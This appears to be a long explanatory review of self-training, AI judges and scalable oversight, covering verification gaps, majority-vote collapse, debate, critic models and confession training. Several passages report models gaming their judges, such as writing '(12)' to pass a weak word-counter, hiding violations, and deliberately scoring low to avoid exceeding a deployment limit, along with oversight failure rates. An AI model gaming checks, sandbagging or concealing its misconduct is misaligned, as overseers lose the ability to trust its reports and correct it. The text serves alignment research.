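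### How much filtering can add

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge keeps 270 of the 300 right ones and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so 56% of the answers it keeps are right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, it keeps 420 of them, and that share falls to 39%.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 3 for the stricter judge and 1.5 for the more lenient one. A judge that accepted 90% of each kind would leave the odds unchanged.

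Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the gain from this kind of filtering:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the judge, and $J$ is the average quality of the answers. The judge gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 to keep the answer or 0 to discard it. In the example, the gap is 26 percentage points with the stricter judge and 9 with the more lenient one. When the writer and the judge are the same model, one round of training would raise $J$ by the size of the gap if the model learns to reproduce the filtered answers.

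The formula filters the answers to each question separately, so the gap would be zero for a model that always got the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong. Filtering across all the questions would still give a cleaner training set, but it would contain no better answer to any question than the model already gives. The example therefore assumes that every question is equally hard.

A five-point gap means more for a model that is 90% accurate than for one that is 30% accurate. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the most the model could have gained.

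### Models and tasks with no gap

To measure these gaps, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from open base models in the Llama, Qwen and Yi families and had the models judge them. On mathematics problems, nearly every judging method produced no gain for the smallest models and Llama 2 7B. Among larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score out of ten. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend.

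The team also had models judge each other's answers. A stronger judge increased the gain, while a stronger writer reduced it, because its mistakes were harder to detect.

Sudoku should suit self-training, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. But the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even checking a grid took more reasoning than those models could manage, and that the models had probably seen far more examples of people checking mathematics than Sudoku.

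On factual questions, filtering added less than one percentage point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, including the 72B model, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues' conclusion that recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it is too general, because Davidson and colleagues found facts that models could recognise but not recall. However, Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on wrong answers that someone else had made up, whereas self-training requires a model to reject its own wrong answers.

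Repeating the process soon stops helping. If the stricter judge in the example kept the same acceptance rates, accuracy would rise from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92% over three rounds. In practice, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. One reason is that a judge repeats its mistakes. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, further filtering won't remove them.

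Self-training also made the models' answers less varied. The trained models were more likely than before to produce a right answer in a few samples per question, but less likely to produce one in many samples. Song and colleagues think the judge may have rejected rare right answers, leaving the model to converge on wrong ones.

Some apparent gains came from formatting rather than judging. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap because fine-tuning taught them to put their answers in the required format.

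### Sharpening what the model already knows

Training a model on its own answers can improve it, even though those answers contain no information that the model lacked. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) explains this as sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards responses the model can already recognise as better, so that it writes them more often.

Their theory uses the simplest possible verdict, the log-probability that the model gives a whole response. A model can calculate this easily for any response it is shown, but finding its most probable response may require an enormous search. Training does some of that search in advance. With reinforcement learning and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, the best policy is

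$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a larger exponent, which concentrates the probability on the response that was already most likely. Whether this helps depends on whether that response is right. The table shows the probability of the right answer in two cases. In the first, the right answer starts at 40% and five wrong answers start at 12% each. In the second, the right answer starts at 30%, one wrong answer starts at 40%, and three others start at 10% each.

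| | Right answer starts in the lead | Wrong answer starts in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 69% | 32% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 88% | 29% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | over 99.9% | 4% |

Repeated rounds compound the effect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that recalculates the log-probabilities after each round. With $\beta = 1$, the exponent doubles each round, and the probability of the right answer in the last column goes from 30% to 32%, then 24%, then 9%.

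Sharpening also depends on the model sampling good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the best response. A method that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this limit for some simplified models, but it would still search for the response to which the model assigns the highest probability, and that response may be wrong.

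Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and fine-tuned models on the most probable one. Compared with taking the original model's most probable token at each step, this improved Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% in relative terms on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K. But choosing the most probable response from more samples made GPT-3.5 do worse on GSM8K, because short responses tend to be more probable and left out the reasoning it needed.

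### Does learning to judge improve writing?

A model might also learn to write better answers by practising judgement, without training on the answers it chooses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) compared two kinds of training for Qwen2.5 models. One rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems. The other showed the model its own solutions and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether each was right.

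| Model | Writing accuracy, trained to write | Writing accuracy, trained to judge | Judging accuracy before training | Judging accuracy, trained to write | Judging accuracy, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Writing accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and judging accuracy is measured on solutions written by a different model. Models trained only to judge wrote solutions about as well as models trained to write them. They also used fewer tokens, and the 7B model used about a quarter as many.

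Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves a model's writing, but that learning to write does not improve its judging. The results for the two smaller models support this. But training the 7B model to write raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge. If the pattern disappears as models get larger, the conclusion may not apply to today's strongest models.

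The models trained to write were also fairly easy to match, at least at the smallest size, where that training added little. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a majority vote over the 1.5B model's answers scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to write, and 55.2% after training to judge.

To find out why judging helps, the researchers gave the 7B models partly finished solutions containing deliberate errors. The model trained as a judge recovered from these errors more often, apparently because it had learned to catch errors while writing. It may also have become better at mathematics in general, since judging a solution often means working through the problem.

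Alternating between training to judge solutions and training to write them gave all three models higher average accuracy (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%) than training only to write. But a program decided whether each verdict was correct by checking the solution against a reference answer. The experiments show that practice at judging can improve writing when the right answers are supplied, but they don't show that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked verdicts.

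### Learning from its own verdicts alone

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) tested that directly. The researchers gave Gemma 3 models logic puzzles that involve working out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. They did not give the models the correct answers. Each model judged each of its own solutions several times, and the researchers discarded any solution whose verdicts were too mixed. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected.

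In another version, the model revised solutions it had judged wrong. If it judged the revision correct, the two solutions became a preference pair. All the training puzzles in the table below had two or three islanders, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
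| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The column for own verdicts shows results with the best of four cut-offs for discarding mixed verdicts. The 1B model got worse with the other three. When the 12B model could revise its solutions, training on its own verdicts brought it within one point of training with correct labels.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model must already solve about 30% of the puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. Their results show only that such a threshold would lie between 7.8%, where training barely helped, and 31%, where it clearly helped. The 30% figure also cannot be a general rule, since Qwen-2 72B had a large gap on Sudoku while solving only 8.8% of the puzzles. The quality of a model's verdicts probably matters more than its starting accuracy.

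Self-training improved the 4B model only modestly on harder puzzles. On those with six to eight islanders, its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round and 19.7% after three. Switching to puzzles with four or five islanders in the second round brought it to 20.6%. With correct labels in place of the model's own verdicts for that second round, it reached 29.8%.

Correct labels helped more in the second round than in the first. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts in the first round and correct labels in the second, it averaged 53.3% on all the puzzles, the same as with correct labels in both. With the order reversed, it averaged 48.0%. Its own verdicts were good enough for the easy puzzles at the start but could not replace correct labels on the harder ones.

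These results fit the sharpening account. Self-training made a single answer more likely to be right but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. The model had mostly become more consistent on puzzles it could already solve sometimes.

Training on a broad collection of reasoning problems, including proofs and open-ended science questions, produced smaller gains. Gemma 3 4B rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues think the model couldn't reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, although the training problems may also have been too different from the tests.

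### Building a better judge

Self-training depends heavily on the quality of the verdicts, so one solution is to keep training the judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, which a program can't mark by comparing final answers. The developers trained a language model to find faults in proofs. Because a judge can invent a fault to justify a low score, they also added a check of whether the reported faults were real, which they called meta-verification.

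The developers then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems before submitting its work. As that model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the judge has to improve as well. The developers had the judge use more computation to label the hardest proofs automatically, then trained it on those labels. If a single check misses a fault half the time, eight independent checks will all miss it only 0.4% of the time. Checks by the same model are not independent, so the benefit is smaller, but training on slow, careful verdicts can still improve the model's quick ones.

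This process does more than ask a model which of its answers it prefers. It also trains the judge and uses another check to limit how often the judge reports errors that don't exist. The model did well in mathematics competitions, but those results don't show how much each part of the process contributed.

Another way to get better verdicts is to combine several judges. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, like the lenient judge in the filtering example. If their mistakes are independent and we keep only answers that all three accept, we keep 73% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the original answers are right, then 59% of the answers we keep are right, compared with 39% with a single judge. If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 39%.

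Song and colleagues tested three ways of asking a model for its verdict. For Qwen-2 72B, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7. The methods made somewhat different mistakes, even though the same model gave every verdict.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces Weaver, a system that combines several imperfect judges to choose among sampled answers. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level questions, fitted curves of accuracy against the number of samples level off at about 72% for majority voting and 84% for Weaver, although the chance that at least one sample is right approaches 99%. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a simpler combination of judges has a slightly higher ceiling than Weaver, at 72% against 69%. These ceilings are extrapolations, so small differences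 between them may not mean much.

### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Some self-training methods replace the judge with a vote. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. This needs no labels, so developers can use it on the test questions. But the most common answer may be wrong, so training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

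*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that, in practice, when training went on too long, the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on separate test questions collapsed at about the same time.

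*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Training on science questions for 846 steps led Qwen2.5-3B to give 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions, including one it had solved correctly in its reasoning. Asked how much sucrose to add to a solution, it worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

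Less extreme failures are harder to notice. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-7B on majority votes with training it on correct answers, using problems from the 2024 AIME. With majority votes, the model's answers came to agree with each other much faster but were no more accurate.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026) finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse if developers add it to the reward before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, but not if they add it afterwards. The spread shrinks as the answers converge, so dividing by it makes the bonus larger when more variety is needed. The paper also proves that a method which encourages all answers equally leaves their order unchanged, so it can keep a right answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one.

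When a model trains on its own majority votes, an answer's early lead can be difficult to reverse. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this training as a race between the leading answers and offers a way to predict, before training starts, which questions don't yet have a settled winner. Developers could use that prediction to choose which questions most need a tool, a separate judge or a human label.

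Majority votes can nevertheless train a model well for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why they sometimes work about as well as correct labels. It looks at the combined effect of a batch of questions. If wrong votes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out, while right votes may reinforce a shared skill. Wrong votes with a common cause would not cancel. For example, a model that consistently miscalculates percentages will make related mistakes on many questions, and training on its votes would reinforce the error.

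*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several attempts to make voting safer. One method, TTRL-Guard, is designed to detect when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. Another, CoVo, also rewards reasoning that consistently supports its own conclusion over competing ones. This would probably penalise the model that calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0, but it would do less about an error that stays consistent from the first step to the last.

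Developers can't tell from the reward alone whether self-training is still working, because the reward rises both when a model improves and when it collapses. Testing the model on a few hundred questions with known answers, kept out of training, would let them distinguish the two and decide when to stop.

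## Can a model that judges better than it writes oversee itself or other models?

Developers can test a self-trained model on questions with known answers, but they also want models to do work that people can't easily check, such as large programs and original research. One proposal, which researchers call scalable oversight, is to have AI systems help people judge that work. It will succeed only if judges can supervise writers more capable than themselves.

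### Why judging might be easier

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that if evaluating work is easier than generating it, a person with an AI assistant should have an advantage over a similarly capable AI whose work they are judging.

Recursive reward modelling applies this idea in stages. People first train a model on a judging task that they can check themselves, such as finding errors in a short summary. They use that model to help them judge a harder task, train another model on the resulting judgements, and repeat. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The opposing model can win by pointing out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it alone.

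Much of Leike's evidence comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

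That figure is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it might be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

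### Why judging might be harder

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get this intuition from problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

Some commenters replied that a judge doesn't need to handle every possible program, since a judge who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this fails against a writer trying to deceive the judge, because that writer will look for programs that only seem simple.

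The discussion then turned to using a second AI to search for faults. This could help because a security hole in a large program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Another commenter objected that fixing each reported fault never proves that none remain. Wentworth similarly thinks peer review is easier than writing papers only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything.

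Wentworth later described the dispute as one about delegation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, and he expects the same problem when people delegate AI research to AI.

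### A product of two primes and a new fridge

Both arguments are easier to assess with specific examples. If you ask a model for a number that is the product of exactly two primes, it can multiply 89 by 97 and answer 8,633. With much larger primes, the multiplication is still easy, but no practical method is known for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Wentworth is right about this request, because writing an answer is easier than checking it.

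But if you also ask for the two primes, you only have to multiply them and confirm that each is prime, which a computer can do quickly even for very large numbers. A judge can sometimes make a hard check easy by asking for evidence along with the answer.

In the comments on his 2024 post, Wentworth gives the example of asking which fridge would be best for you. No proof could settle this, because you can't describe what you will want from a fridge precisely enough to check the proof's assumptions. You can still compare two fridges far more easily than you can build one, as Leike would predict. But you will compare only the qualities you notice, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the others.

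Judging something can therefore be much easier than making it and still be too hard to do well. A judge that catches most serious faults may be good enough for ordinary delegation, but not when a single missed fault could be disastrous. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, so both arguments may apply within the same field.

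### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran the founding experiments on this kind of assistance. They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to describe a flaw.

The team asked labellers to list the flaws in summaries, and for some summaries also showed them eight critiques written by the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the planted flaw. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45% of the time with them. The team judged 73% of the labellers' unassisted critiques and 71% of their assisted ones to be valid, so the labellers had not started accepting every complaint.

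Even with help, the labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. People could also do the task in about ten minutes. The result therefore shows that critiques help people who are not fully careful, but not that they help people judge work beyond their own ability.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model:

| Ability | What the model does | How the researchers measured it |
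|---|---|---|
| Generation | Writes an answer | Average quality of one answer |
| Discrimination | Judges whether an answer has flaws | Quality of the better of two answers, according to the model's judgement |
| Critique | Describes a flaw in words | Quality of the better of two answers, according to how serious the described flaws are after someone has checked them |

This puts all three on the same scale. The researchers compared the chosen answer with the first of the two. A perfect chooser would have a win rate of 75%, because the first answer is already the better one half of the time, and that counts as a tie, or half a win.

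Discrimination and critique both beat generation except when a model could not do the task at all. The comparison between discrimination and critique is more important for oversight. If a model is better at discrimination, it can detect flaws that it doesn't explain to the person relying on it. The result depended on the task:

| Task | What a critique had to identify | Stronger ability |
|---|---|---|
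| Summaries | Any flaw | Discrimination |
| Logic puzzles | A condition that the answer breaks | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Reading comprehension | A wrong answer and its correction | Critique |

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. But as models grew, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same on summaries. It may have shrunk on most of the tasks with exact answers, though not on reading comprehension.

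Flaws that the model left unmentioned might explain only part of the gap. A model could learn that one labeller's style tends to go with poor summaries, and then mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it. The measure also favours critique, because a model can guess at flaws and rely on a person or a program to discard the invalid complaints.

Leike was encouraged that the gap was small, and wrote that his team had since struggled to show the problem clearly on toy tasks and code. He still found it worrying that larger models had not closed the gap. A small gap on summaries is also limited reassurance, because the models learned how to judge summaries from labels written by humans. If the labellers never notice a kind of flaw, the model may learn neither to detect it nor to describe it.

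### Training critics with reinforcement learning

The critics in the 2022 study learned by imitating people, so they were unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI instead used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to find faults in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each one, so the researchers had known faults to train and test on.

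On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, and most of those examples were not code.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. DeepSeek addresses the same problem in proofs by checking whether reported faults are real, as described earlier.

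Code suits this method because someone can often run a program to see whether a reported bug is real. But if a critic says a policy proposal would have bad effects in 20 years, the person checking this has to make much the same judgement as the person who wrote the proposal.

### When the writer is much stronger than the judge

Debate works best when the debaters can give the judge evidence to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Model judges were right 48% of the time without debate and 76% with it, while human judges were right 60% of the time without debate and 88% with it.

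Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again improved on the judge's own answers when only the debaters could read the text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. That case is closer to supervising an AI that reasons better than its judge.

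In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails as the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to catch or resist the other, and fitted curves to the results. They also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

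They used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to measure general ability. At a difference of 400 points, the stronger player would normally win about 91% of contests. The estimated chance that nested oversight succeeds across a gap of that size was:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of bluffing | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

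Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, all ten steps in a ten-step process succeed only about 60% of the time. The estimates come from simple games and fitted curves, so the exact percentages may not apply to real projects. They differ enough between games to suggest that no single gap in ability is safe for every kind of work.

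The gains that Song and colleagues measured from filtering mathematics answers also depended on the relative strength of judge and writer.

### Errors that survive selection

A judge's average accuracy can also be misleading, because the errors that matter most are the ones left after the judge has made its selection. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 10% of answers with obvious faults and 90% of answers with subtle ones. Now suppose that training against this judge changes what the writer produces, while the judge stays the same:

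| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 40% |
| Answers with obvious faults | 30% | 5% |
| Answers with subtle faults | 10% | 55% |
| Answers that the judge accepts | 72% | 90% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 88% | 50% |

Before training, only a quarter of all wrong answers have subtle faults, but three-quarters of the wrong answers that the judge accepts do. Training then makes those faults common. The developer sees the acceptance rate rise from 72% to 90%, but the share of right answers falls by a third. The judge would still score 88% accuracy if tested on the original answers.

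OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes deliberately training a model using scores from a weaker model. The weaker model then rated the trained model's answers as more accurate than before, but a stronger model rated them as less accurate.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happened because the tasks set a word count for each sentence and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its actual length, and the judge often accepted the label.

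Before relying on a judge, developers should therefore test it on answers from a model trained against it. They also need a better judge or known answers to grade those tests, and for the hardest tasks they may have neither.

### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge can still leave a bias similar to the self-preference described earlier. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

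Measuring this requires a correction for chance, since two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers used

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

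Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

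In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The judge overrated both models and ranked the weaker one higher.

The researchers then compared the mistakes of 130 open models. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The finding dates from February 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued in the strongest models of late 2026. If it has, replacing one strong judge with another will catch fewer additional errors than it would have a few years ago.

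Differences between models can also be useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% average of the smaller models that supervised them.

The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. The supervisors were smaller, but they had already been trained on each task and were more accurate than their students at the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a different supervisor than for using a less capable one.

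A copy of the writer is the most similar judge possible, so it is a poor choice for catching honest mistakes. But it may be well suited to reporting shortcuts the writer took knowingly.

### Training a model to report its own violations

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method for training a model to make such reports, which OpenAI calls confessions. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

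Barak and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a hard programming task. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving it honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so it gets more reward by trying to fool the judge. In the confession, lying again may also work half the time. But if the model shows exactly how it cheated, the judge only has to confirm that one claim. If the judge does so more than half the time, the model earns more reward by confessing honestly.

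This relies on a point made by commenters on Wentworth's post, that a named fault is easier to check than an answer with no known faults. The judge doesn't have that advantage when a model says it followed every instruction, because verifying the claim means searching the whole answer for violations.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That rate could depend partly on how often the model misbehaved. If 4.4% is a share of all responses and the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

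In the word-count experiment, the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its wrong word counts. The judge could not count reliably, but it could recognise an error once the model had pointed it out in its confession.

Almost all of the missed violations occurred when the model was confused by its instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore don't remove the main weakness of using a copy of a model as its judge, because a model that believes a false statement will honestly report that its answer was accurate.

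### Later results on confessions

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to say that it had failed a particular objective when it had misbehaved, but changed little when it had behaved well. Some of the improvement could come from the model writing more thorough reports rather than becoming more honest.

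Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to do badly because developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most cases the judge counted as missed, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions people ask and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

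Confession training changes weights that the model also uses for its ordinary work, so it could in principle make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change those answers.

A model that admits its failures may stop doing so if later training rewards only success. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times, and the final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

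Very small differences in training could change how often a model reported its failures. In the most extreme of eight tests, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, varying only the random sampling. The resulting models reported between 11% and 88% of their failures. A developer who finds that one model reports its mistakes can't assume that another will, even if both were trained the same way.

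These were small models, and their reinforcement learning, unlike confession training, did not reward them for admitting failure. Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that clearer training makes behaviour more consistent. When nothing in the prompt determined whether a model should begin with a polite phrase, its use of the phrase varied from 0% to 90% between runs. With a marker in the prompt to show whether the phrase was required, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. They also made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

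A model's confession can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since language models often invent citations without being trained to.

False confessions matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 100 of 10,000 tasks and confesses to 95 of those violations. If it also confesses falsely in 20% of the other tasks, reviewers will receive 1,980 false confessions, and fewer than 5% of all confessions will be true. If the false-confession rate is 2.5% instead, about 28% will be true. Reviewers could quickly dismiss a false confession that cites a particular sentence or line of code, but they would need much longer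 to check one that describes only a general tendency.

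## Is correct ranking evidence that a model is aligned?

Confessions come after a model has misbehaved, but developers would rather know in advance how it will act. The easiest way to check is to ask it. They can show it an honest answer and a dishonest one and ask which is better, or describe a plan and ask whether it would be wrong. Even if the model reliably prefers the safe or honest option, it may not choose that option itself.

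*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended", which includes keeping to the limits it has been given. This definition is about how a model acts, whereas a ranking test measures how well it judges responses. A model's judgement can improve when its conduct doesn't, as happened when preference training raised ranking accuracy while win rate fell. A high score on a reward benchmark is even weaker evidence about conduct, since the reward model isn't the model that acts.

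### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 aligned and 100 misaligned models take a ranking test, and 95 of the aligned models and 90 of the misaligned ones pass. A model that passes then has a 95 in 185 chance of being aligned, or 51%, up from 50% before the test. Five aligned and ten misaligned models fail, so a failure lowers the chance to 33%.

Ranking responses correctly is only weak evidence that a model is aligned if misaligned models do it nearly as often as aligned ones. That assumption is plausible, although nobody has measured the real rates. To rank responses correctly, a model needs to know what people approve of, and it can learn this from its training text regardless of how it later behaves. A model would need the same knowledge to deceive people.

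| Misaligned models that pass | Chance of being aligned after a pass | Chance of being aligned after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

Adding more questions helps only if the results are independent. After twenty independent passes at the rates in the top row, the chance that the model is aligned would rise to 75%. But if the same 90% of misaligned models and the same 95% of aligned models pass every version of the test, the chance is still 51% after twenty passes. A better test would be one that misaligned models usually fail. To design one, we need to know how a model can judge well and still act badly.

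### Inability, unapplied judgement and disposition

One possibility is that the model can't produce the better response. It may recognise an honest and tactful reply to a grieving customer without being able to write one, just as it may recognise a proof that it couldn't have found.

A model can also have the right judgement and not apply it. It would call an action harmful if asked, but nobody asks during the task, and it is reasoning about the next technical step. Or training may have disposed it to put something else, such as finishing the task, ahead of what it judges to be right.

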